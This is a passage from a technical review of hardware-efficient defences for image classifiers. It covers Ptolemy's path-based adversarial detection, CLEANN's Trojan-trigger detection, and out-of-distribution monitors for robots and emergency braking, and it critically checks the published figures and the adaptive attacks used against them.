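The 2% slowdown claimed for Ptolemy applies to one version running on AlexNet. On ResNet18, the same version more than doubles the time per image. Gan and colleagues explain that deeper networks have more important neurons, so extraction takes too long to overlap fully with inference. This is a serious limitation because few designers would choose AlexNet for a new product. AlexNet is old and classifies only 55% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

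The most accurate version, backward cumulative, is impractical on ResNet18 because it would take almost 8 seconds per image at 250 MHz. Inference takes tens of millions of clock cycles on this accelerator, and 10 million cycles take 40 milliseconds at that clock rate.

Even on AlexNet, the forward version uses 16% more energy than inference alone. When Gan and colleagues reduced the accelerator's precision from 16 bits to 8, the added latency stayed at 2.1% but the added energy rose to 33%. Embedded accelerators commonly use 8 bits, so 33% is probably the better estimate for a battery-powered device.

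The versions differ less in accuracy than in overhead. Averaged over five common attacks on AlexNet, the backward cumulative version has an AUC of 0.94. The forward version has an AUC of about 0.89, which is 0.03 below that of Effective Path, an earlier software method from several of the same researchers. On ResNet50, a more realistic network for ImageNet, the backward cumulative version has an AUC of 0.900, barely above Effective Path's 0.898.

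Raising $\theta$ does not always help:

| | $\theta=0.1$ | $\theta=0.5$ | $\theta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Relative latency | 4.7 | 12.3 | 25.7 |
| Relative energy | 2.9 | 7.7 | 15.6 |

A low $\theta$ misses important neurons, while a high $\theta$ takes twice as long and includes so many neurons that the paths of different classes overlap.

Skipping layers gives the best trade-off between accuracy and speed in the paper. When the backward cumulative version extracted only AlexNet's last three layers, it kept nearly all its accuracy and its relative latency fell from 12.3 to 1.1. This makes the total time 11.2 times shorter and cuts the time added by detection about a hundredfold. For the forward version, starting at a later layer saves no time, because extraction already overlaps with inference, but it reduces energy use by 8.4%.

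AlexNet may be an unusually easy case, because its last three layers are dense and have relatively few neurons. ResNet18 has only one dense layer. Gan and colleagues report similar trends for ResNet18 but give no figures, although a large saving matters most for that network.

### The comparison with DeepFense

When Gan and colleagues rebuilt DeepFense on their simulated accelerator, using ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, the forward version of Ptolemy added 89% less latency than a single DeepFense defender. Although it is the least accurate of Ptolemy's four versions, its average AUC was 0.11 higher than the published figure for DeepFense with 16 defenders.

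Both leads are hard to reconcile with other published figures. The AUCs Rouhani and colleagues reported for 16 defenders on CIFAR-10 average about 0.93 over the same five kinds of attack. A lead of 0.11 over that average would give Ptolemy an AUC above 1, which is impossible. Gan and colleagues may have used a different set of DeepFense results. For the Carlini and Wagner attack alone, they report 0.96 for Ptolemy and 0.93 for DeepFense, a more believable gap.

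The speed comparison has a similar problem. A single DeepFense defender is roughly a second copy of the network, so its relative latency should be about 2 if the copies run one after the other. If Ptolemy adds 89% less time than DeepFense, its relative latency should be about 1.1. Yet the forward version's relative latency was 2.1 when the same network ran on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size. At 2.1, Ptolemy would be no faster than DeepFense. The paper does not explain the difference, so a designer should measure both systems before relying on the comparison.

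Ptolemy probably still has the advantage over larger DeepFense layouts. Eight defenders add about eight times the work of inference, while both of Ptolemy's absolute-threshold versions add much less.

### An attacker who imitates a normal image

Gan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything about the model and the defence. Such an attacker would like to give an altered image the same path as a normal image of the target class. Standard attacks follow gradients, but a neuron is either in the path or not, so the path gives them no gradient to follow. The attack therefore copies the normal image's activations instead, by minimising

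$$\sum_i\|z_i(x+\delta)-z_i(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the change to it, $x_t$ is a normal image from another class, and $z_i$ gives the activations in layer $i$. The attacker tries five normal images, each from a different class, and keeps the result with the smallest total.

The altered images fooled AlexNet every time. The average squared change per pixel was 0.007, or a typical change of about 0.08 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. When the attack copied all eight layers, Ptolemy detected it less well than it detected ordinary attacks, but still fairly well. The average AUC appears to be between 0.8 and 0.9 in Gan's charts. Detection hardly depended on how similar the original and target classes were, so an attacker would gain little by choosing a similar target class.

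This is a more serious test than many defences receive, but it sets the attack a harder task than a real attacker would face. To escape detection, an image only needs most of its important neurons to fall in the class path, which combines the paths of many images. It doesn't need to match the activations of any particular normal image. A better attack might use a smooth approximation of $S$ and suppress only the neurons outside the class path. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that matching all the activations is more than the attacker needs, and suggest smarter searches as future work.

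The test also leaves out the version that a designer would most likely want, which saves computation by checking only the last three layers. An attack that copied only those layers was easier to detect than ordinary attacks, apparently because Ptolemy was checking the other five layers too. The same attack might work much better against the three-layer version. Skipping layers barely reduces accuracy against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, but its effect against an informed attacker is unknown.

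There is good reason to want an independent evaluation of Ptolemy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They found that no single strategy worked on all thirteen, which did not include Ptolemy, and that each attack needed careful tuning to its target.

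### Tests by other researchers

Nobody outside the original team seems to have published a test of Ptolemy itself, although its code, class paths and adaptive attacks are public. Samavatian and colleagues note in their DNNShield paper that Ptolemy, unlike DNNShield, needs profiling in advance, but they did not test it.

The nearest thing to an independent test is a study of Effective Path, which closely resembles Ptolemy's backward cumulative version. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares Effective Path with the paper's own detector on several networks. The table shows results for a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The method in the last column uses neurons from the same paths but replaces the similarity score with a classifier based on how strongly those neurons respond.

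| Input | AUC, similarity score | Caught at 5% false positives | AUC, activation values |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | 0.729 | 8% | 0.998 |
| PGD | 0.791 | 29% | 0.983 |
| JSMA | 0.959 | 80% | 0.970 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.867 | 39% | 0.856 |
| DeepFool | 0.876 | 41% | 0.854 |
| House numbers from SVHN | 0.792 | 31% | 0.972 |
| Fooling images | 0.417 | 0.1% | 1.000 |

These results are much worse than those Gan and colleagues report for Effective Path, where Ptolemy's AUC on ResNet18 was similar. The comparison calls for some caution because Zhao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and used another group's implementation. The networks and attack settings also differ. Still, the detector misses most Carlini and Wagner images at a false positive rate of 5%, despite an AUC of 0.867.

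Fooling images are meaningless patterns that a program evolves until the network classifies them with high confidence. The similarity score does worse than guessing on them. Zhao and colleagues explain that when the network is as confident about a bad input as about a normal one, the two have much the same path. The last column supports a slightly different explanation, in which the chosen neurons respond abnormally to fooling images but the path misses this because it records only whether each neuron was important, not how strongly it responded. Keeping a few activation values might fix this weakness with little extra memory, though it would not help against the Carlini and Wagner or DeepFool attacks.

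Ptolemy's score discards the same information, so it may share the weakness. High-confidence adversarial images are the obvious way to test this, since they defeated most of the other defences that Samavatian and colleagues tried. The Carlini and Wagner images in Ptolemy's evaluation had low confidence.

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes a related detector that keeps more of the activations. It uses angles to compare an image's activations at every layer with the average for each class. On a 20-layer ResNet, it caught 80% of adversarial images at the threshold that best separated them from normal ones. Finding that threshold required both normal and adversarial images, and a designer would not have adversarial images from a new attack.

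Zhao and colleagues also timed Effective Path in software. Extracting one path took 0.34 seconds on a small digit classifier and 24 seconds on the 44-layer network. At 24 seconds per image, profiling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take two weeks. If 100 images per class are enough, as they were for Ptolemy, profiling would take about seven hours. A designer would have to repeat it for every combination of settings.

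## CLEANN and the detection of Trojan triggers

DeepFense, DNNShield and Ptolemy protect a model that its owner trained or trusts, but in a Trojan attack, the attacker supplies the model. *CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence for someone who has bought a trained model that may be infected. The buyer has the model's weights and a few hundred clean, unlabelled images, but has no training data and does not know what the trigger might look like. CLEANN checks each image before it enters the model, then checks the model's features just before the last layer.

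### What earlier run-time checks cost

Most triggers work on any image, and *STRIP* (2019) exploits this. It blends each incoming image with several clean ones and runs the model on every blend. Blends of a normal stop sign get varied and uncertain predictions, but if the sign carries a trigger, the model usually keeps predicting the attacker's class. STRIP measures the uncertainty of each prediction as entropy, $-\sum_i y_i\log_2 y_i$, where $y_i$ is the probability of class $i$. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 1 and a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.08. STRIP flags an image if the average entropy of its blends is too low.

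On a data-centre GPU, inference took 4.63 milliseconds and the check with ten blends took another 6.125, for a relative latency of 2.32. The ten extra runs took so little time because the GPU processed them together. On an embedded accelerator that a single image fully occupies, the check would take about ten times as long as inference, for a relative latency of about 11.

*SentiNet* (2018) uses gradients to find the part of the image that most influenced the prediction, which requires backward passes through the network. It detected 98.5% to 99.2% of attacks, but its designers say it could be impractical for real-time uses such as autonomous driving. *Februus* (2019) searches in a similar way, then uses an image-generating network to paint over the suspicious region. When *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) tested a version of Februus, the results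 depended heavily on two settings, one of which determines how much of the image it paints over.

CLEANN avoids repeated runs and backward passes. In a news release, UC San Diego describes it as a return to signal processing methods that deep learning had displaced for about a decade.

### Searching the image for unusual patches

When a buyer's camera photographs a stop sign with a trigger on it, CLEANN divides the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. An image from GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, is 32 by 32 pixels in colour and so gives 64 patches. CLEANN then applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each patch as a sum of low- and high-frequency waves.

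For a row of four pixels whose brightness changes gradually, such as (2, 4, 6, 8), the transform gives (10, −4.5, 0, −0.3), ordered from the slowest wave to the fastest. The row (10, 0, 10, 0) has the same average but alternates sharply, and its transform is (10, 3.8, 0, 9.2). Natural images mostly resemble the first row. Javaheripi and colleagues averaged 100,000 patches and found that images with a watermark trigger had far more energy in the fast waves than clean ones.

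The transform multiplies pixels by fixed numbers, so CLEANN runs it as an extra convolutional layer in front of the model. It then uses orthogonal matching pursuit, as DeepFense does, to rebuild each patch's 48 frequency values from at most five of the 1,000 patterns in a dictionary. Unlike DeepFense, CLEANN has one dictionary for all classes, so it needs neither labels nor a prediction.

The patterns are clean patches. The program starts with a few chosen at random and adds more, favouring those that the current dictionary rebuilds badly. A patch with a relative error of 40% is four times as likely to be added as one with an error of 10%. This adds unusual but harmless textures to the dictionary, which should reduce false alarms.

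CLEANN builds a mask that has a 1 for each patch with an abnormal reconstruction error and a 0 for each of the others. Erosion then deletes small isolated groups of 1s, which are usually false alarms, and dilation restores the larger groups to their original size. A 4-by-4-pixel sticker overlaps at most four patches, so erosion may delete it too. Javaheripi and colleagues expect this analyser to miss physical triggers such as stickers sometimes, and they rely on the second analyser to catch them.

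CLEANN suppresses the marked regions before the image enters the model, so this first check delays inference.

### Rebuilding the features

The second analyser works on the penultimate layer's activations, which the last layer uses to choose a class. CLEANN compresses these activations (to 85 numbers for GTSRB) and rebuilds them from a dictionary of clean images' activations. It then expands the result to full size and passes it to the last layer in place of the original activations.

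CLEANN's reconstruction of the features can restore the correct label. In an invented example with three features, the score for "stop" is the sum of features 1 and 2, and the score for "speed limit" is feature 3. A clean stop sign has the features (0.8, 0.6, 0), so "stop" wins by 1.4 to 0. A trigger raises feature 3 to 2, and "speed limit" wins by 2 to 1.4. If CLEANN rebuilds the features from the clean pattern (0.8, 0.6, 0), feature 3 returns to 0 and "stop" wins again. Feature 3 has changed by 2, and this large reconstruction error raises the alarm.

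However, a dictionary that includes clean speed-limit signs will have patterns that are strong in feature 3. CLEANN may use up to 50 patterns to rebuild the features on GTSRB, and with enough of them it could reproduce the trigger's effect along with the stop sign. Label recovery therefore depends on the trigger producing a combination of features that clean images don't have.

### From a false alarm target to a threshold

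CLEANN measures how abnormal a reconstruction error $x$ is by its distance from the errors of clean data:

$$dist(x)=(x-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)^T$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean error and $\Sigma$ is the covariance. If the error is a single number, the distance is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean, so an error three standard deviations away has a distance of 9. CLEANN flags a patch if its distance is at least $\epsilon^2$.

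Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this happens to clean patches. If the error consists of $d$ numbers, the average distance of clean patches is exactly $d$. Distances are never negative, so if more than a share $d/\epsilon^2$ of the patches had a distance of at least $\epsilon^2$, those patches alone would push the average above $d$. Therefore

$$P(dist\ge\epsilon^2)\le\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}$$

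whatever the shape of the distribution.

CLEANN treats an image as suspicious if at least one patch is. For 64 independent patches, the false positive rate is then at most $1-(1-d/\epsilon^2)^{64}$. If the buyer wants at most 1% false alarms, this gives

$$\left(1-\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}\right)^{64}\ge 0.99\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}\le 1-0.99^{1/64}\approx 0.000157$$

The threshold $\epsilon^2$ must therefore be at least about 6,370 times $d$.

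The formula assumes that patches are independent, which is unrealistic because a grainy photograph is grainy everywhere. The assumption hardly matters here, because even without it the chance that at least one patch raises an alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances, 64 × 0.000157, or 1.005%. It matters more that images in service resemble the clean images the buyer started with. Fog or a dirty lens could change the errors of every patch, and the bound would no longer apply.

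The bound is also extremely loose. With $d=1$, the threshold is 80 standard deviations from the mean. If the errors followed a bell curve, 3.8 would be enough for the same false alarm rate. Real errors probably have longer tails, but a threshold of 80 would still miss many triggers that a lower one would catch. The buyer could instead run the analyser on clean images and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them, much as DeepFense does.

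With few clean samples, the guarantee may not be available. The version of the inequality for $N$ samples adds a term, $d/N$, that raising the threshold doesn't reduce. The 430 clean GTSRB images contain 27,520 patches. If $d=1$, the extra term is 0.00004, which is below the permitted 0.000157. If $d$ is 48, one number for each frequency value, the term is 0.0017, more than ten times the permitted value. Javaheripi and colleagues don't give the value of $d$ that they used.

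### The published thresholds

The paper's parameter table lists $\epsilon^2$ as 0.0005 for the first analyser on GTSRB, but the formula gives a minimum of 6,370 for a 1% target. A threshold of 0.0005 would flag any patch more than 0.02 standard deviations from the mean, which is nearly all of them. The listed value therefore can't follow the paper's definition of $\epsilon^2$.

The numbers make more sense as values of $d/\epsilon^2$, the upper bound on the false alarm rate per patch. A value of 0.0005 gives a bound of about 3% per image on GTSRB. On VGGFace, a set of photographs of 2,622 people, each image has 784 patches, and the bound would be 32%. This is much higher than the false alarm rate the results imply, but the bound is loose and could easily be that far off. The distances might also be on some other scale, and a buyer reproducing CLEANN would have to find the thresholds by experiment.

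The thresholds also vary with the trigger. On VGGFace, the first analyser's threshold is 0.0005 for the square trigger and 0.0008 for the watermark. This analyser checks only the image, so at a given threshold it makes the same errors on clean faces whichever Trojan the model contains. Javaheripi and colleagues say they chose the settings to preserve accuracy on clean data, but that doesn't explain why this threshold differs between triggers. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't adjust the threshold to suit it.

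The reported number of clean images may also be too low. CLEANN has to measure normal reconstruction errors on images outside the dictionary, because an image in the dictionary can be reconstructed perfectly from itself. The second analyser's dictionary has 500 patterns for MNIST and 2,622 for VGGFace, the same as the numbers of clean images the paper reports, so Javaheripi and colleagues presumably used more images to measure the errors.

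### Results on three datasets

The tests cover two kinds of Trojan, both from 2017. BadNets adds a trigger to some of the training images and labels them with the attacker's class. TrojanNN designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, then modifies the weights so that those neurons produce the attacker's class. The MNIST and GTSRB models contain BadNets Trojans, and the VGGFace models contain TrojanNN ones.

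| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with CLEANN | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Correct label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4×4 square | 100% | 0% | 0.1 | 98.7% |
| GTSRB, 4×4 square | 99.4% | 0% | 0.0 | 94.7% |
| GTSRB, 6×6 Firefox logo | 99.8% | 1.7% | 0.4 | 83.5% |
| VGGFace, 59×59 square | 93.5% | 0% | 0.8 | 70.1% |
| VGGFace, watermark | 58.6% | 0% | 2.0 | 41.4% |

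On VGGFace, the model identifies only 74.9% of clean faces correctly, so a label recovery rate of 70.1% is close to the best possible. The rate for the watermark is much worse, at 41.4%, and Javaheripi and colleagues attribute this to the watermark covering important parts of the face.

In the paper's accuracy formula, a false alarm counts as a wrong answer, so the lost accuracy implies false alarm rates of about 0.1% on MNIST, 1.1% for the square on VGGFace and 2.7% for the watermark. These rates are low compared with DeepFense's, although the two systems detect different attacks.

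Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect, which reconstruct the trigger from the model and then retrain the model, left attack success rates of up to 3.7% and 9.7%. Februus matched CLEANN's 0% attack success rate for the square on GTSRB and restored slightly more labels (96.5%), but it lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy and needs an image-generating network. The watermark comparison is less fair because, before any defence, the watermark fooled CLEANN's model only 58.6% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the models used with Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect.

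Setting up CLEANN took about 11 seconds for GTSRB and 51 for VGGFace on a desktop GPU. Almost all of this time went into compressing the penultimate layer's activations and building their dictionary. The 11 seconds are about 1.8% of the time needed to train the GTSRB model, so a buyer could easily repeat the set-up after every model update.

### Why the reconstruction suits an FPGA

Orthogonal matching pursuit is hard to speed up because the circuit must subtract the pattern chosen in one round before it can choose the next. On GTSRB, the circuit can process the 64 patches in parallel, with five rounds each, but the second analyser may need 50 consecutive rounds on a single short list of numbers.

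CLEANN needs little arithmetic. Comparing 64 patches with 1,000 patterns of 48 values in five rounds takes about 15 million multiplications, and the second analyser adds about 2 million. A large GPU can do this many in a tiny fraction of a millisecond if they are all ready at once. But the software version of CLEANN processed only 28 images a second on a server GPU, too few for a camera that takes 30, and 11 on the processor of a Jetson TX2 board.

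Javaheripi and colleagues built circuits for the reconstruction on the UltraScale board that Rouhani and colleagues used for DeepFense. Three features of the design reduce the waiting:

- Separate circuits handle successive steps of the calculation, so one can start before another has finished all its work.
- The circuit keeps the previous round's factorisation and adds one column, which avoids recalculating the amount of every pattern from scratch.
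- The dictionaries stay in block RAM, so the circuit doesn't have to wait for DRAM.

The FPGA performed the reconstruction up to 10 times as fast as an ordinary processor and up to 18 times as fast as a GPU. The larger gap for the GPU fits the explanation that parallel hardware helps little with this step.

Keeping the dictionaries on the chip limits the choice of board. The two GTSRB dictionaries hold about 84,000 numbers, or 170 KB at 16 bits each. The VGGFace dictionaries hold almost 1.6 million numbers and need about 3.1 MB, roughly six times the block RAM of the smaller board in the DeepFense tests.

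Javaheripi and colleagues made the circuits as parallel as the board allowed, without using a layout program like DeepFense's. The defence seems to have been the only thing running on the FPGA, so the speedup would probably be smaller on a device where the protected model takes up most of the chip.

### Triggers without sharp edges

The first analyser works best if triggers contain high frequencies, and the triggers available in 2020 generally did. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found high frequencies in every type of trigger they examined. A sticker adds them through its sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures adds them by making neighbouring pixels differ more. A detector they trained on the frequencies of clean and artificially damaged images caught 98.5% of triggers on average.

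They then designed a trigger without these traces. Their program repeatedly calculates which change to the pixels would push images towards the target class, and smooths that change with a filter before adding it to the trigger. A model trained on CIFAR-10 images with the finished trigger assigned images containing it to the target class 97.25% of the time, and its accuracy on clean images fell by only about one percentage point.

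Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *MISA* that smooth triggers violate CLEANN's assumption about high frequencies. There seems to be no published test of CLEANN on such triggers. The first analyser would probably miss most of them, because a faint, gradual change across the whole image leaves each patch looking much like a clean one. Zeng and colleagues improved their own detector by training it on a smooth trigger. It then recognised that trigger with 82% accuracy and caught 89% of images with other filtered triggers. CLEANN learns only from clean images, so training it on a trigger would make it a different method.

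The second analyser has a better chance. Kiourti and colleagues' detector, MISA, calculates how much each pixel or activation contributed to the prediction and looks for unusual patterns. It caught none of the images with smooth triggers when it examined pixels, but 98.8% when it examined intermediate layers. For triggers made with Instagram filters, the rate rose from 0.3% to 94%. The intermediate layers therefore contain evidence of such a trigger even when the pixels look normal.

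This only partly supports CLEANN. CLEANN checks a single layer, and MISA's success varied greatly with the layer. On GTSRB models, MISA caught 98.9% of triggered images at layer 12 and 0.2% at layer 20. MISA also needs the contributions as well as the activations. When Kiourti and colleagues trained the same kind of anomaly detector directly on the last layer of activations, it flagged 63% to 76% of triggered images but also 70% to 100% of clean ones. CLEANN's reconstruction may separate triggered images from clean ones better, but it uses much the same information.

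MISA is far too slow for most embedded devices. On a desktop machine with four GPUs, it took about 91 times as long as inference. It also flagged roughly 15% of clean images.

STRIP doesn't depend on frequencies, but it has other weaknesses. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in its designers' tests. Kiourti and colleagues tried it on more than 400 infected models with a wider range of triggers. For triggers in a fixed position, it caught 88% on CIFAR-10, 50% on MNIST and 26% on GTSRB. Blending the input with a clean image can cancel the trigger, for instance when the clean image is white in the same place. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that STRIP missed more than three quarters of its triggered CIFAR-10 images.

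An attacker who sells the model has a further advantage over all these detectors because they can shape the model's features as well as the trigger. If they trained it to give triggered stop signs the same penultimate-layer activations as real speed-limit signs, the second analyser would have nothing unusual to detect. Javaheripi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about CLEANN.

A buyer can also check the whole model before installing it, which takes no time or energy on the device. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes how to search the last layer's weights for abnormal statistics. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) reports AUCs for separating infected models from clean ones. For WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, the AUC was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but 0.84 on CelebA, a dataset of faces. For triggers that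 change with each image, the AUC on CelebA was 0.75. A run-time detector would still be useful for the Trojans that such a check misses.

Whichever method the buyer chooses, they should test it on the version of the model that will run on the device. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) applied five defences, including STRIP, to BadNets models. The overall detection rate was only 20% at full precision, but it fell to zero with 8-bit weights, while the Trojan still worked more than 99% of the time. CLEANN may have a similar problem, because its second analyser depends on activations that quantisation changes. The buyer would have to rebuild that analyser from the quantised model but could keep the first, which checks only the image.

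## Out-of-distribution detectors on a small robot and in emergency braking

An object detector trained only on images of dry roads may overlook a pedestrian in heavy rain. An out-of-distribution detector, called a monitor below, compares each image with the training data and stops the vehicle if the difference is too large. Michael Yuhas, Arvind Easwaran and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University have built several monitors for small robots, where the main difficulty is detecting an unfamiliar image early enough to stop before a collision.

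In their first attempt, reported in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) drove a robot with a Raspberry Pi 3B+ towards an obstacle 40 times. It hit the obstacle five times. In every run, the monitor scored at least one image above the alarm threshold, but in those five the result arrived after the impact. The monitor typically took about half a second per image, and its last two checks before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds. The threshold was already low enough that a fifth of normal images scored above it, so lowering it further would have caused many needless stops.

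### Two ways to recognise unfamiliar images

The group's later monitors use a variational autoencoder. An encoder network summarises an image as a few dozen latent variables, each a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Training keeps the curves for normal images close to a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. The monitor measures how far a new image's curve is from the standard one with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

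$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

A curve with mean 0 and variance 1 scores 0, and one with mean 2 and variance 1 scores 2. The device needs only the encoder to compute the score, so it can leave out the decoder.

In the first design, the β-VAE detector, training also encourages each latent variable to respond to a single property, such as rain or brightness. The designer picks the variable that responds most to the property of interest. The monitor then converts each score into a p-value, the share of normal calibration images that score at least as high.

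One low p-value is weak evidence, so the monitor combines the values from recent frames. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this with

$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon\,p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}\,d\epsilon$$

For $\epsilon=0.5$, each factor is $0.5/\sqrt{p_i}$. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three such p-values in a row multiply it by 125. The integral averages over all values of $\epsilon$, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

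The processing time per image does not include the delay from waiting for several frames. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated emergency braking, the autoencoder versions that raised no false alarms took 18 to 20 frames, or just under a second, to detect rain heavier than in training. The car started at 90 to 100 km/h, and at that speed it would travel about 25 metres in that time.

The second design, from *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021), looks for unfamiliar motion. It calculates the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture has moved since the last frame. One encoder processes the horizontal movements and another the vertical ones, and the monitor uses the divergences of both. Falling snow moves in ways the training videos don't contain, whereas ordinary traffic on a new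 street should look normal.

### The genetic search

Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, tuned both detectors for two robots. One had a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory, and the other had a Raspberry Pi 4B with a Coral Edge TPU, a small Google accelerator attached by USB. Their method changes how the device prepares each image, then reduces the network's precision, and finally divides the work between processes.

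For the β-VAE detector, each candidate is a combination of three settings:

- the image width, from 3 to 224 pixels
- the interpolation method, which calculates the new pixels when the image is resized
- colour or greyscale

A genetic algorithm starts with five candidates, combines the settings of the better ones, changes some at random and repeats. Yuhas and colleagues ran separate searches for small, medium and large images. A single search would probably have settled on large images and produced no fast candidate.

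The score for each candidate is the harmonic mean of its AUCs for rain and for unusual brightness. With colour images 26 pixels wide, the detector had an AUC of 0.823 for brightness but only 0.5 for rain, which is no better than guessing. The harmonic mean of these is 0.62 and the ordinary mean is 0.66, so the score slightly penalises a detector that works for only one property.

| Version | Width | Interpolation | Colour | Score, 32-bit | Score, 8-bit |
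|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29 | Bilinear | Grey | 0.802 | 0.817 |
| Medium | 86 | Nearest pixel | Grey | 0.813 | 0.834 |
| Large | 212 | Nearest pixel | Grey | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Original | 224 | Bilinear | Colour | 0.831 | 0.836 |

The headline result for this detector is a 37.5% shorter response time with a 3.5% loss of AUC. The loss matches that of the small 32-bit version, whose AUC of 0.802 is 3.5% below 0.831. That version processes about a sixtieth of the original number of pixels, yet the response time falls by only 37.5%, so much of it must come from steps that don't shrink with the image.

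For the optical-flow detector, the response time fell by 51.2% and the AUC by 0.7%, from 0.997 to 0.990. The AUC of 0.990 is for the 8-bit version with images of 96 by 128 pixels. The genetic search seems unnecessary here, because six image sizes, four interpolation methods and five numbers of consecutive flows make only 120 combinations. Three searches of 100 generations with five candidates each allow up to 1,500 evaluations. Trying every combination would have been simpler and certain to find the best one.

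The search also needs examples of the conditions the monitor is supposed to flag as unfamiliar. Yuhas and colleagues added rain, snow and brightness changes to their images digitally, and the AUCs they report are the scores from the search itself. Performance in real rain could be worse, and the search does not measure performance in fog or with a cracked lens. Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge the same limitation in their follow-up, *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024).

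The β-VAE scores are also too low for a robot that stops at every alarm. Bansal and colleagues' version had an AUC of 0.852, slightly higher than any in the table. It detected 95.5% of unusually bright images but also flagged 25% of normal ones.

### Lower precision and a missing function

Quantisation had mixed results. With small images, the 8-bit β-VAE detector ran faster on the Jetson's CPU than the other versions did on its GPU. Its score also rose slightly, perhaps because Yuhas and colleagues recalculated the calibration scores for the 8-bit network. But 16-bit arithmetic was usually slower than 32-bit on the GPU, probably because converting the numbers took more time than the faster calculation saved. Lower precision did not speed up the original optical-flow detector on the Jetson.

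The Coral chip caused a more serious problem because it can't run leaky ReLU, the activation function in the original β-VAE. Leaky ReLU lets a small fraction of each negative value through, while plain ReLU, which the chip supports, replaces all negative values with zero. The encoder's output includes $\ln\sigma^2$, which is negative when the variance is below 1, as it is for most normal images. With plain ReLU, the variance could never fall below 1, and the latent variables no longer separated rain from brightness.

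Yuhas and colleagues solved this by having the encoder output $\sigma^2$ itself, which is never negative. By their measure, the variables then separated the properties better than in the original. The optical-flow detector also needed a new activation function, but it doesn't depend on this separation, so a simple replacement was enough.

Bansal and colleagues also shrank the networks. Removing one dense layer from the β-VAE reduced it from 67 MB to 27 MB, and storing the full network in 8 bits reduced it to about 18 MB. They found that a network that rebuilds images less accurately can still detect unfamiliar ones well, because detection depends only on unfamiliar images scoring higher than normal ones. A designer therefore has to measure how well the network detects unfamiliar images after each change, rather than relying on the training loss.

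### One process or several

The robots run the Robot Operating System (ROS 2), which passes messages between programs. The designer can put the whole detector in one process or run each step in its own. Separate processes can work on different images at once, which should increase throughput.

In practice, the β-VAE detector responded more slowly as a chain of processes than as a single process on all the hardware, and it handled no more images per second. Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the processes spent their time waiting while the system moved data between memory and storage.

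They took all these measurements with the detector running alone. In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) then ran an optical-flow monitor, an object detector and a lane follower together on one Jetson Nano. Running alone, the monitor took 53 milliseconds on average with images of 60 by 80 pixels. With all three programs running, they could say only that it always responded within 800 milliseconds. This was fast enough to stop the robot when they dropped confetti in front of it as artificial snow. The object detector slowed down the most. It took 163 milliseconds alone, but far longer once the programs had filled the memory and used nearly all the processor time. A monitor can therefore meet its own deadline and still slow down the network it is supposed to protect.

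### Counting both kinds of failure

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, address this by tuning the object detector and the monitor together. DeepFense's optimiser fits as many defenders as it can into the space left over, but this one can also shrink the protected model to make room. Its objective is risk, the probability of each failure multiplied by its severity:

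$$R=P(E_0)\,S(E_0)+P(E_1)\,S(E_1)$$

$E_0$ is a failure to brake at a hazard, and $E_1$ is braking without one. Yuhas and Easwaran give $E_0$ a severity of 3 because it can cause a head-on collision, and $E_1$ a severity of 1 because another car may hit the vehicle from behind. The weights resemble the injury classes in ISO 26262, a car safety standard. Those classes rank injuries but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so treating a class 3 injury as exactly three times as bad as a class 1 injury is a choice.

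The car brakes if either network signals it to. With a monitor, $E_0$ therefore happens only if both networks fail, but a false alarm from either is enough for $E_1$. If a network misses its deadline, the device stops it, discards its work and takes no action. At a hazard, a late object detector is as bad as one that detects nothing. On an empty road, a missed deadline does no harm and can prevent a false alarm.

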